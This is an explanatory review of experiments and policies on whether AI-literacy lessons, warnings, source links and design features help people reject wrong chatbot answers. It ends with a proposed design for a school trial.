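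The lesson also made people less inclined to keep using AI, which fits Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know more about AI are less keen on it. But Pinski also tested a learning app, AiLingo, that made people's attitudes to AI more favourable, so the effect on enthusiasm evidently depends on the lesson.

*Knowing About Knowing* found that a tutorial showing people that AI advice can be wrong made no overall difference to how well they relied on it. The tutorial seemed to help people who had overestimated their own performance and harm those who had underestimated it.

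However, luck alone could produce this pattern, as it could among the medical students in Hayden and colleagues' study. People who overestimate their score have often just had an unlucky round, and those who underestimate it have often had a lucky one. Comparing the same people's results before and after the tutorial doesn't rule this out.

### Learning to resist persuasion

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial with 274 American adults, tested whether people who understand language models are harder to persuade. About half the participants played the part of a language model for roughly 15 minutes. They chose the most likely next word, imitated model answers, and picked the better of two replies. After each choice, they learned whether it was good and read a short explanation. Some examples dealt with stereotypes and manipulation. The other participants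 watched a video about the history of AI.

Every participant then talked to a chatbot that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or promoted certain options while helping them book a hotel. Participants knew they would not lose real money.

People who took the role of a language model in the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than people who watched the video, with a margin of error from 4% to 65%. Among those who watched the video, 32.4% gave money to the chatbot that had no cause. If the tutorial had the same effect for that chatbot as in the trial as a whole, about 22% of people who took it would have given money.

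Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the request from a real charity. The researchers acknowledge that the tutorial may have built general resistance rather than an ability to recognise manipulation. They also see some signs of discernment. Among those persuaded, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity (an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18, compared with $60.82). But the tutorial also affected who was persuaded, so these averages compare different kinds of people. None of the three situations had a right answer, so the trial provides only indirect evidence about overreliance.

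### Learning more without doing better

Schools often judge AI lessons by asking students how much they have learned. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, surveyed 205 students before a one-day workshop and 163 after it. Afterwards, students reported knowing more about AI and feeling more confident using it, and the share who recognised that Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5% to 65.6%. The researchers had no comparison group and did not test whether students could reject a wrong answer. If the students' confidence grew faster than their skill, they might have become easier to mislead.

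Lessons can also fail to teach what they are meant to. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with ordinary written material. On one set of questions, average scores rose from 0.46 to 0.65 with the simulations and from 0.37 to 0.70 with the written material. On questions about language models, some scores fell in every group.

Even when people feel better informed, that may not be why they behave differently. The tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. Trust didn't explain the tutorial's effect either, because it fell about as much after the history video. Among the French students, answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with final scores (0.01).

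The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not detectably better informed about its limitations. They may have already known the limitations. If so, many of them accepted wrong answers even though they knew ChatGPT makes mistakes, and telling them again would have done little good.

### Facts, practice and feedback

The four experiments with chatbots taught different things in different ways:

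| Experiment | Length of lesson | Practice | What changed | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | About 4 minutes | None | Students rejected more right answers | Wrong answers accepted |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two videos | None during the lesson | The AI copied users' wrong rankings less exactly | Errors carried over, final accuracy |
| Fan and colleagues | About 15 minutes | Playing a language model, with feedback | People were harder to persuade, for good causes and bad | Trust, compared with the other group |
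| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Judging answers and revising prompts | Students asked more follow-up questions | Ability to tell good prompts from weak ones |

The French workshop had the clearest effect on what people did with a chatbot. It was the longest of the four lessons, and the students practised the skills they would need in the test. These experiments can't separate the effects of practice and length. Long training doesn't guarantee protection against overreliance, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. The tests also differed, since the French students could question the chatbot and the Estonian students could not.

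Practice is still a plausible explanation. A student who has only read that chatbots make mistakes has a reason to doubt their answers but no routine for acting on that doubt. The Estonian results fit this. Students who had read the full text took no longer to decide whether to use ChatGPT's answers (1.56 minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 1.64), so they apparently rejected more answers without checking them more carefully. Workshop students, by contrast, had a specific step to take when an answer seemed incomplete, and they took it about twice as often as the others.

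Taking more time did not clearly improve judgement. In the Estonian experiment, students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (correlation −0.41), but students who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them (correlation 0.35). The slower students may have already been suspicious, or they may have looked for errors and been unable to tell whether there were any.

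Facts about AI seem most useful when they describe particular errors, such as Copilot's guesses at column names. The text that Chiang and Yin tested, for example, described when the AI system would become less accurate. Similar advice about chatbots is harder to write and goes out of date. The Estonian text was written in 2024, when ChatGPT still got many simple puzzles wrong. Leading models now solve such puzzles easily, so a student who remembers that lesson will doubt answers that are nearly always right. A habit of asking what is missing from an answer should stay useful for longer.

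Feedback also looks promising. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received both feedback and payment showed much higher discernment. A teacher could give feedback by asking students to accept or reject a series of chatbot answers, then showing them which were wrong. Many of the answers would need to be right, so that students couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

Lessons on AI cannot teach people everything they need to know to judge an answer. The Estonian students usually got the puzzle wrong even after correctly rejecting ChatGPT's answer, and more practice with chatbots would not have taught them the maths.

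It is also unclear how long any benefits last. The French students took their test two days after the workshop, while the Estonian students and the participants in the persuasion trial took theirs right after the lesson. A student who asks more questions two days after a workshop may have stopped by the end of term, particularly if the chatbot's answers are usually right.

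## Do warnings, sources and checking tools protect people whatever their ability?

Warnings and source links beside a chatbot's answer could protect people who know little about AI or dislike effortful thinking, because they don't depend on people taking a course or remembering a lesson. In experiments, most such measures have mainly changed how much people trust or follow AI in general, rather than how well they judge which answers to trust. Links to good sources did improve that judgment, although most people never opened them.

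### Telling people to be careful

The simplest measure is a sentence reminding people to check. *To Rely or Not to Rely? (2024)* tested one on about 400 American online workers, along with two more elaborate measures. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated two quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

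One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third group saw red highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out GPT-4o's recommendation themselves.

The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. These are the results for cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

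| Advice on logic questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discernment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The reminder did best, and was the only intervention that reduced overreliance without also reducing the use of right advice. But each group was small, and the 17-point gain in discernment has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The researchers used the ratio between the two rates instead, and on that measure the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.04). It was the only significant result among 12 such comparisons, so it may have been luck. On the estimation questions, none of the three interventions clearly improved people's judgement.

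The researchers also doubt that the reminder would keep working. Someone who sees the same sentence under every answer, including the many right ones, will probably stop reading it.

A more forceful instruction did no better. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right about 80% of the time. Some had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, and others sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants to stay cautious, decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and treat their own intuition as a useful sign of errors. They told the rest that the AI was very good, though not perfect, and that they should use it.

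The cautioned participants ended up agreeing with 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% for the other group. Peters and Scharlau overstate this result when they conclude that the instruction made performance worse. On a signal-detection scale, the AI's advice improved people's ability to sort the images by 0.85 in the cautioned group and 0.89 in the other, a difference well within the margin of error. The clearest effect was that cautioned participants gained slightly less from right advice. Both groups knew the AI made mistakes, so the experiment shows only that extra emphasis on caution had very little effect.

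### Longer warnings about health

People might take a warning more seriously if it described what can go wrong. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this with 500 American adults. Of these, 384 read cards that each described a chatbot risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. The other 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", under some sample conversations. Everyone looked at the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and then answered questions about their attitudes.

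The warning cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about risks specific to health reduced it more than cards about general risks, even though both used health examples. Some participants also read about how language models cause these problems, for example by generating probable text without keeping track of sources. This had no clear effect on their trust (p = 0.07) or on their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot. This is discouraging for AI lessons, many of which teach this kind of knowledge.

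Nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject an answer, so it can't show whether the cards made people's decisions more accurate. Average confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot was about the same with the cards (3.85 out of 5) as without them (3.97).

Participants' comments suggest why lower trust may not lead to better decisions. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One concluded that AI could not be trusted at all. Others thought the examples were unrealistic because the chatbots they used gave better answers, which one of them attributed to paying for ChatGPT. They may have been right, and if so, the cards were a poor guide to the risks they faced.

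### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots could also help people judge their answers by including explanations and links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They showed 308 American adults a fictional chatbot's answers to eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the answers from the chatbot, called Theta, were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

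The last column of this table, calculated from the other results, gives the share of questions people would get right if Theta were right 95% of the time and they still agreed with it at the same rates.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discernment (percentage points) | Accuracy if Theta were right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 65% |
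| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 75% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 77% |

Discernment was so low because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The wrong answer to such questions usually seems more plausible than the right one.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. The increase seems to have been larger for right answers, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. This is much better evidence of improved judgement than there is for any of the warnings.

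The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people were most accurate with sources alone. If Theta were right more than about 57% of the time, people would do better with both sources and an explanation, because explanations lead people to accept more right answers. If Theta were right 95% of the time, they would do even better by accepting every answer.

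Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and accepted the wrong one the other 63%. Without opening a link, they gave the right answer 24.2% of the time. The links may not explain all of this difference, because the people who opened them may have been more careful in general.

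These links were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and the pages mostly contained accurate information, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Sources that only look reassuring can do harm. *Just Checking (2025)*, a blog post, describes research by Li and Aral in which citations made people trust AI-generated text more, even if the citations were wrong or invented. Real pages can also mislead people. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, many websites gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, people had outside information alongside ChatGPT's answers and benefited from links to authoritative sites, but many people still believed two false statements the researchers had planted about medical symptoms.

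Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers that had explanations. Because there were only three such questions, some of this gap may reflect the questions themselves.

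Numerate people should have an advantage with a contradiction like this, since they can see that 213 is about half of 430 without looking anything up. Kim and colleagues did not test numeracy, but the high rate of agreement suggests that most people either didn't do the arithmetic or didn't let it change their minds.

### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

A chatbot's style also affects how readily people believe it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half the participants saw answers that began with "Amazing question!" and contained emojis and emotional words. The other half saw the same information in a neutral style. The friendly style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (odds ratio 2.1).

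The paper describes this as an increase in overreliance, which is true but incomplete. The friendly style also seems to have nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer (odds ratio 1.9), although this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The style had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. A neutral chatbot might therefore reduce people's agreement with right and wrong answers about equally, without improving their judgement.

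Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a chatbot's tone together with tools for checking its answers. Each of 477 people sent a question from a list to what they were told was a new health assistant. Every answer was false, including one that claimed ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. One group saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, a second could press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to press the button before continuing, and a fourth had none of these.

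People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar think this is because its style made people less likely to see it as a machine that lacks human judgement. According to McVerry, the warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who pressed a button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it.

A checking tool has an advantage over a warning because it can give people information about the particular answer they are reading. An accurate tool should reduce belief in false answers and increase belief in true ones. But Liao and Sundar used only false answers, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the buttons helped people distinguish true answers from false ones. People who chose to press a button may also have already been more suspicious of the answer.

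### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing pushes people to think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)* explains that it comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they act on a first impression.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think (2021)*, which predates ChatGPT. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice first. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient to replace:

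| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It barely changed accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with cognitive forcing. People therefore became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but lower accuracy when the AI was right offset most of the gain when it was wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 69% with immediate suggestions and 65% with cognitive forcing.

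Later results with language models are mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one group received advice without the final answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. On the estimation questions, the share of people who moved at all towards wrong advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. This group spent far longer on the advice than the group given plain advice. Some of them probably decided that working out the recommendation wasn't worth the effort.

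*Who Does What? (2026)* cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. It also warns of "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many alerts that they start ignoring them. People tend to dislike the features that work best, so companies have little reason to build them into chatbots.

Another approach is to show people how they have been using the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people practised fractions with an assistant that gave the full solution only if they asked for it. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds of asking for a full solution (odds ratio 0.47), and those who saw it did better on a later test without AI. Awarding more points for working independently had no detectable effect. The experiment did not test whether people noticed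 wrong solutions, but it does show that a message during use can change what people do, at least when it concerns their own behaviour.

### Who benefits most?

A measure that works on average could still do little for the people who most need protection. *To Trust or to Think* checked for this by comparing people who scored high and low on a four-item questionnaire about need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Cognitive forcing, such as a 30-second wait, helped the high scorers more. This makes sense, because a wait gives people time to think but can't make them use it.

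Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with their health warnings, at least for people's confidence about when to use chatbots. Before the warnings, participants answered two test questions about language models. Among those who saw only the usual disclaimer, the lowest scorers trusted chatbots most and felt most confident. The reported results imply that the risk cards reduced trust by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale among people who got both questions wrong, and by only 0.1 among those who got both right. Confidence fell by about 0.6 points in the first group and rose by about 0.3 in the second. It also fell among people with a low need for cognition.

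Zhou and colleagues treat the rise in confidence among people with more AI knowledge as a sign that they could use the warnings. That is possible, but confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, and several of the earlier experiments found people confident in wrong answers. The fall in confidence among people who knew little about AI may even have been an improvement, since someone who can't tell when a chatbot is reliable is right to be unsure about it.

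These comparisons were also exploratory. The researchers tested ten combinations of traits and outcomes, and only the link between AI literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) was statistically significant after correction for that many tests. The results for trust (p = 0.033) and need for cognition (p = 0.019) need confirmation.

How knowledgeable people feel can also matter. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI advisor. Some had an advisor that they knew would give advice on only some decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they got from this advisor than from one that always gave advice. People who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

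All of the advice was sound, so the self-described experts benefited from accepting more of it. But the researchers had chosen the silences at random, so the selective advisor's advice was no better than the other's. The researchers' explanation is that experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement, and that the silences gave them a rest. If so, an AI system that stayed silent at the wrong moments could make experts more likely to accept its errors too.

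None of these experiments compared how well more and less able people told right answers from wrong ones after a warning or with a link to a source. Still, there is reason to expect that warnings depend more on the reader's ability than sources do. A warning gives people a reason to doubt an answer but leaves them to find the error, which is easier for someone who knows the subject or reasons well. A good source can supply the missing fact, so a reader needs less knowledge to reject a wrong answer. But readers have to open the link, and people who dislike effort may be the least likely to do that. Quoting the relevant sentence from the source next to the chatbot's answer would reduce the effort needed.

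## What do AI-literacy policies require, and does the evidence support them?

Governments increasingly rely on AI literacy to protect people from AI's mistakes. European law requires organisations to promote it among their staff. The European Commission and the OECD have described what schools should teach, and the OECD plans to test students' AI literacy in PISA, its survey of 15-year-olds. Estonia has brought AI into almost all of its upper secondary schools. The evidence justifies developing and testing lessons, but not relying on them as the main protection against wrong answers. None of these policies yet includes a measure of how often people accept such answers.

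| Policy | Who it covers | Measure of success | Count of accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the EU's AI Act | Staff and contractors who work with AI | The organisation takes supportive measures | None required |
| European Commission and OECD framework | Primary and secondary students | Descriptions of basic, intermediate and advanced skill | None, but students practise accepting and rejecting answers |
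| PISA 2029 | 15-year-olds | Scores on questions and simulated tasks | Possible, depending on the final test |
| Estonia's AI Leap | Upper secondary students and their teachers | A randomised trial of effects on learning | Not among the published measures |

### What European employers must do

The European Union's Article 4 applies to companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them. The original version, *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others using AI on their behalf. They had to consider what these people already knew and how they would use the AI, but the article did not define a sufficient level.

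The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers explain in the preamble that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would particularly burden small companies. In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus, a German provider of AI courses, welcomes the decision to soften the duty instead of abolishing it.

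Organisations have a lot of freedom in how they comply. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, they don't need standardised training, an outside certificate or an AI officer. The regulator advises them to record each course's content, length and participants, and to check whether the training met its goals. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. Attendance lists alone may therefore not be enough to protect a company.

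The amendment probably makes little difference to overreliance. The original article didn't require anyone to measure overreliance either. Employers also could not have guaranteed that staff would recognise wrong answers, because researchers have not yet found a lesson that reliably teaches this. Neither version covers someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms at home.

### What schools should teach

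The OECD and European Union's school framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), has 19 competences, according to Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*. They fall into four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Rowe (2026), in an announcement with the same title, says teachers wanted something they could use in existing subjects rather than a new subject.

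The competence most relevant to overreliance is judging whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. At the basic level, students might compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. At the intermediate level, they might plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check the restaurants an AI system recommends. Advanced students might compare AI accounts of a historical event with trusted sources and argue for including one of them in a report.

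These are good exercises because students have something to check the answer against, such as local knowledge or a reliable source. They also involve practice, which may be why the French workshop changed what students did. But the teacher has already told the students to check, and outside the classroom they would have to think of it themselves. Yazan and colleagues' browser logs suggest that people are no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Teachers would also need to include plenty of examples where the AI is right.

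### What PISA might measure

*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) presents the first draft of the plan for testing media and AI literacy in PISA 2029. The experts recommend spending a quarter of the test on analysing and evaluating content, a quarter on creating it, and the rest on three other competences, such as acting responsibly online. Students would answer short questions and do longer tasks with simulated websites and AI tools.

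In one possible task, students would tell a chatbot's accurate answers from its false or manipulative ones. If the OECD included enough of both and reported how often students accepted each kind, it could compare how well students in different countries tell them apart. No existing survey does this on such a scale. If the OECD reported only how many false answers students rejected, the most distrustful students would get the best scores.

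In the draft's main example, students play journalists who must find out whether a news story is true. They search a simulated web, judge the sources they find and report to their manager. The manager has already told them that verifying the story is important, so the task measures how well students check when asked, but can't show whether they would check without being asked.

The researchers recognise a similar problem with short questions, which may not show what students would really do. This is partly why they want longer tasks. They could go further by giving students a task with some other goal, such as planning a trip, and a chatbot that is occasionally wrong. This would show whether students check its answers when nobody has mentioned verification.

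Even a perfect test would not show whether AI lessons work. PISA will probably ask students how much they have learned about AI at school, but schools that teach more about AI may also have better teachers or more able students. Students who report more AI lessons could therefore score higher even if the lessons had no effect.

### Estonia's national programme

Estonia's AI Leap program began in 2025 and covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools in its first year, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical, an online network for public servants. Teachers received training and premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. In January 2026, students got their own app, which OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built on ChatGPT. By March, 7,700 students had activated their accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week.

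The app guides students to work out an answer instead of giving them one. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for. The developers test the app against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to notice their own mistakes. Euronews (2026) reports that the app is also meant to train students to question what AI systems produce.

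The app may reduce overreliance because it gives students fewer finished answers to accept. That benefit would come from the app's design, so it might not help a student who uses ordinary ChatGPT at home. This matters because between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial chatbots for schoolwork before the programme.

Estonia is evaluating AI Leap more seriously than most countries evaluate school programmes. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, which helped to build the product being evaluated. Apolitical reported that results were due later in 2026. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the measures, which include motivation, persistence, recall and how well students plan and monitor their own learning. These measures suit a tutoring app, but a student could improve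 on all of them and still accept most of a chatbot's wrong answers.

### The case for teaching AI literacy

Supporters argue that literacy is useful whichever AI product a person uses. The OECD and the European Union expect the skills in the framework's first area to last as technologies change. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want students to learn more than how to use particular tools. Someone who has learned to look for a good source can do so with any chatbot, even if the company behind it hasn't provided a link to one.

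This is plausible, but none of the experiments described earlier that gave people lessons tested them months later with a different chatbot. Facts about a particular tool's errors are the most useful, but they are also the least likely to apply to the next tool.

AI literacy also leaves decisions to the user. Rowe says students should learn to decide when not to use AI, as well as how to use it. A feature that delays every answer by 30 seconds treats someone checking a drug dose the same as someone looking for a film to watch. A person who understands the risks can take more care over the drug dose than the film, although the experiments give little evidence that people make such choices well.

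The framework also covers bias, energy use, copyright, privacy, and chatbots that agree with users too readily to keep them engaged. These topics are a good reason to teach AI literacy even if students accept as many wrong answers as before, but they don't justify treating the lessons as a safeguard against errors.

### The case against relying on it

The main objection to AI-literacy policies is that they make users responsible for catching mistakes that companies could prevent. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring and reducing overreliance should be central to how companies develop and release language models. They trace overreliance partly to users, but also to product design and to the models, which can be overconfident and too agreeable. They also point out that many organisations may use the same system, so one flaw can cause mistakes in all of them.

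Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and people accept 70% of those errors, or seven. A lesson that lowers this to 60% prevents one accepted error, and only for people who took the lesson. If the company that makes the chatbot halves the number of errors instead, everyone accepts only 3.5, or 4.5 if they trust the more reliable chatbot enough to accept 90% of the remaining errors. Fixing errors can therefore do more than teaching people to look for them, if the company knows how to fix them.

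But companies can't remove every error, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't dismiss the need for user education. They list poor knowledge of where AI systems fail among the reasons even skilled professionals rely on wrong answers. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics also looks beyond technology companies in its independent analysis of AI Leap. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), the analysis identifies 12 risks and assesses how the programme, the state, schools, researchers and technology companies can each reduce them.

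AI-literacy lessons may mainly protect people who can already reason well or know the subject. These people were already less likely to be fooled, so the lessons would do less for those who need them most. Apolitical describes a worry in Estonia that strong students use AI to get ahead while weaker ones let it think for them. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that Laura Kalda, AI Leap's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was not approaching primary schools yet because it did not expect children of that age to have the necessary critical thinking skills.

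Nobody has shown that AI lessons help able students more than weaker ones. The lessons could even help able students less, since they may already know most of what is taught. But the possibility that weaker students gain less is a good reason to report results separately for students of different ability, because the average could improve even if the weakest students didn't benefit at all.

Finally, an organisation can comply with Article 4 without making anyone better at recognising errors. Flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after a 20-hour course, far more training than most employees are likely to get. A company could record that its staff had completed the same course and still not know how many of the chatbot's mistakes they accepted.

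### How to find out whether a lesson works

A good evaluation would randomly assign individual students to an AI lesson or to an equally long lesson on something else. Assigning whole classes is easier but requires far more students. To keep the groups from sharing what they learned, each student could take the lesson alone on a computer. The researchers should also test students who were assigned to the AI lesson but missed it. The French study did not test these students.

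Before the lesson, everyone would take tests of reasoning, numeracy, and knowledge of the subject and of AI. Self-ratings would not be enough, because they partly measure confidence.

Afterwards, students would answer 40 questions as part of their ordinary schoolwork, with a chatbot and the web available and no reminder to check anything. The chatbot should be wrong about as often as current models are on similar questions. If that rate were 10%, each student would see four wrong answers. The errors should be real mistakes that a recent model made, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot. The researchers would explain the wrong answers after the study.

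The main outcome would be discernment. Suppose the lesson lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 60% and of right answers from 95% to 85%. Discernment is then unchanged, and if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, students reject nine more right answers for each error they avoid. The researchers should therefore also report how many questions students finally got right, which shows whether they could replace the answers they rejected with correct ones.

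Such a trial would have to be large because, at realistic error rates, each student would see few wrong answers. With only four per student, chance alone would give discernment a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, and real differences between students might raise it to 32. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement, researchers would need about 655 students in each group, or 1,310 in total. That would also be enough to detect a ten-point difference in benefit between the more and less able halves of the students, but detecting a five-point difference would take about 5,200 students.

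Trials of roughly this size are feasible in schools. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week randomised trial of Google's Gemini as a maths tutor with 1,763 students in 12 schools. Estonia's programme had more than ten times as many students in its first year.

Students should take the test again about six months later, with new questions and a different chatbot. This would show whether the lesson's effect lasts and carries over to other products, as its supporters expect. The researchers could also add a third group of about 655 students who get no AI lesson but use a chatbot that quotes its sources next to each answer. Comparing the groups would show whether lessons in school or a company's chatbot design protects students more, and which helps the weakest students most.
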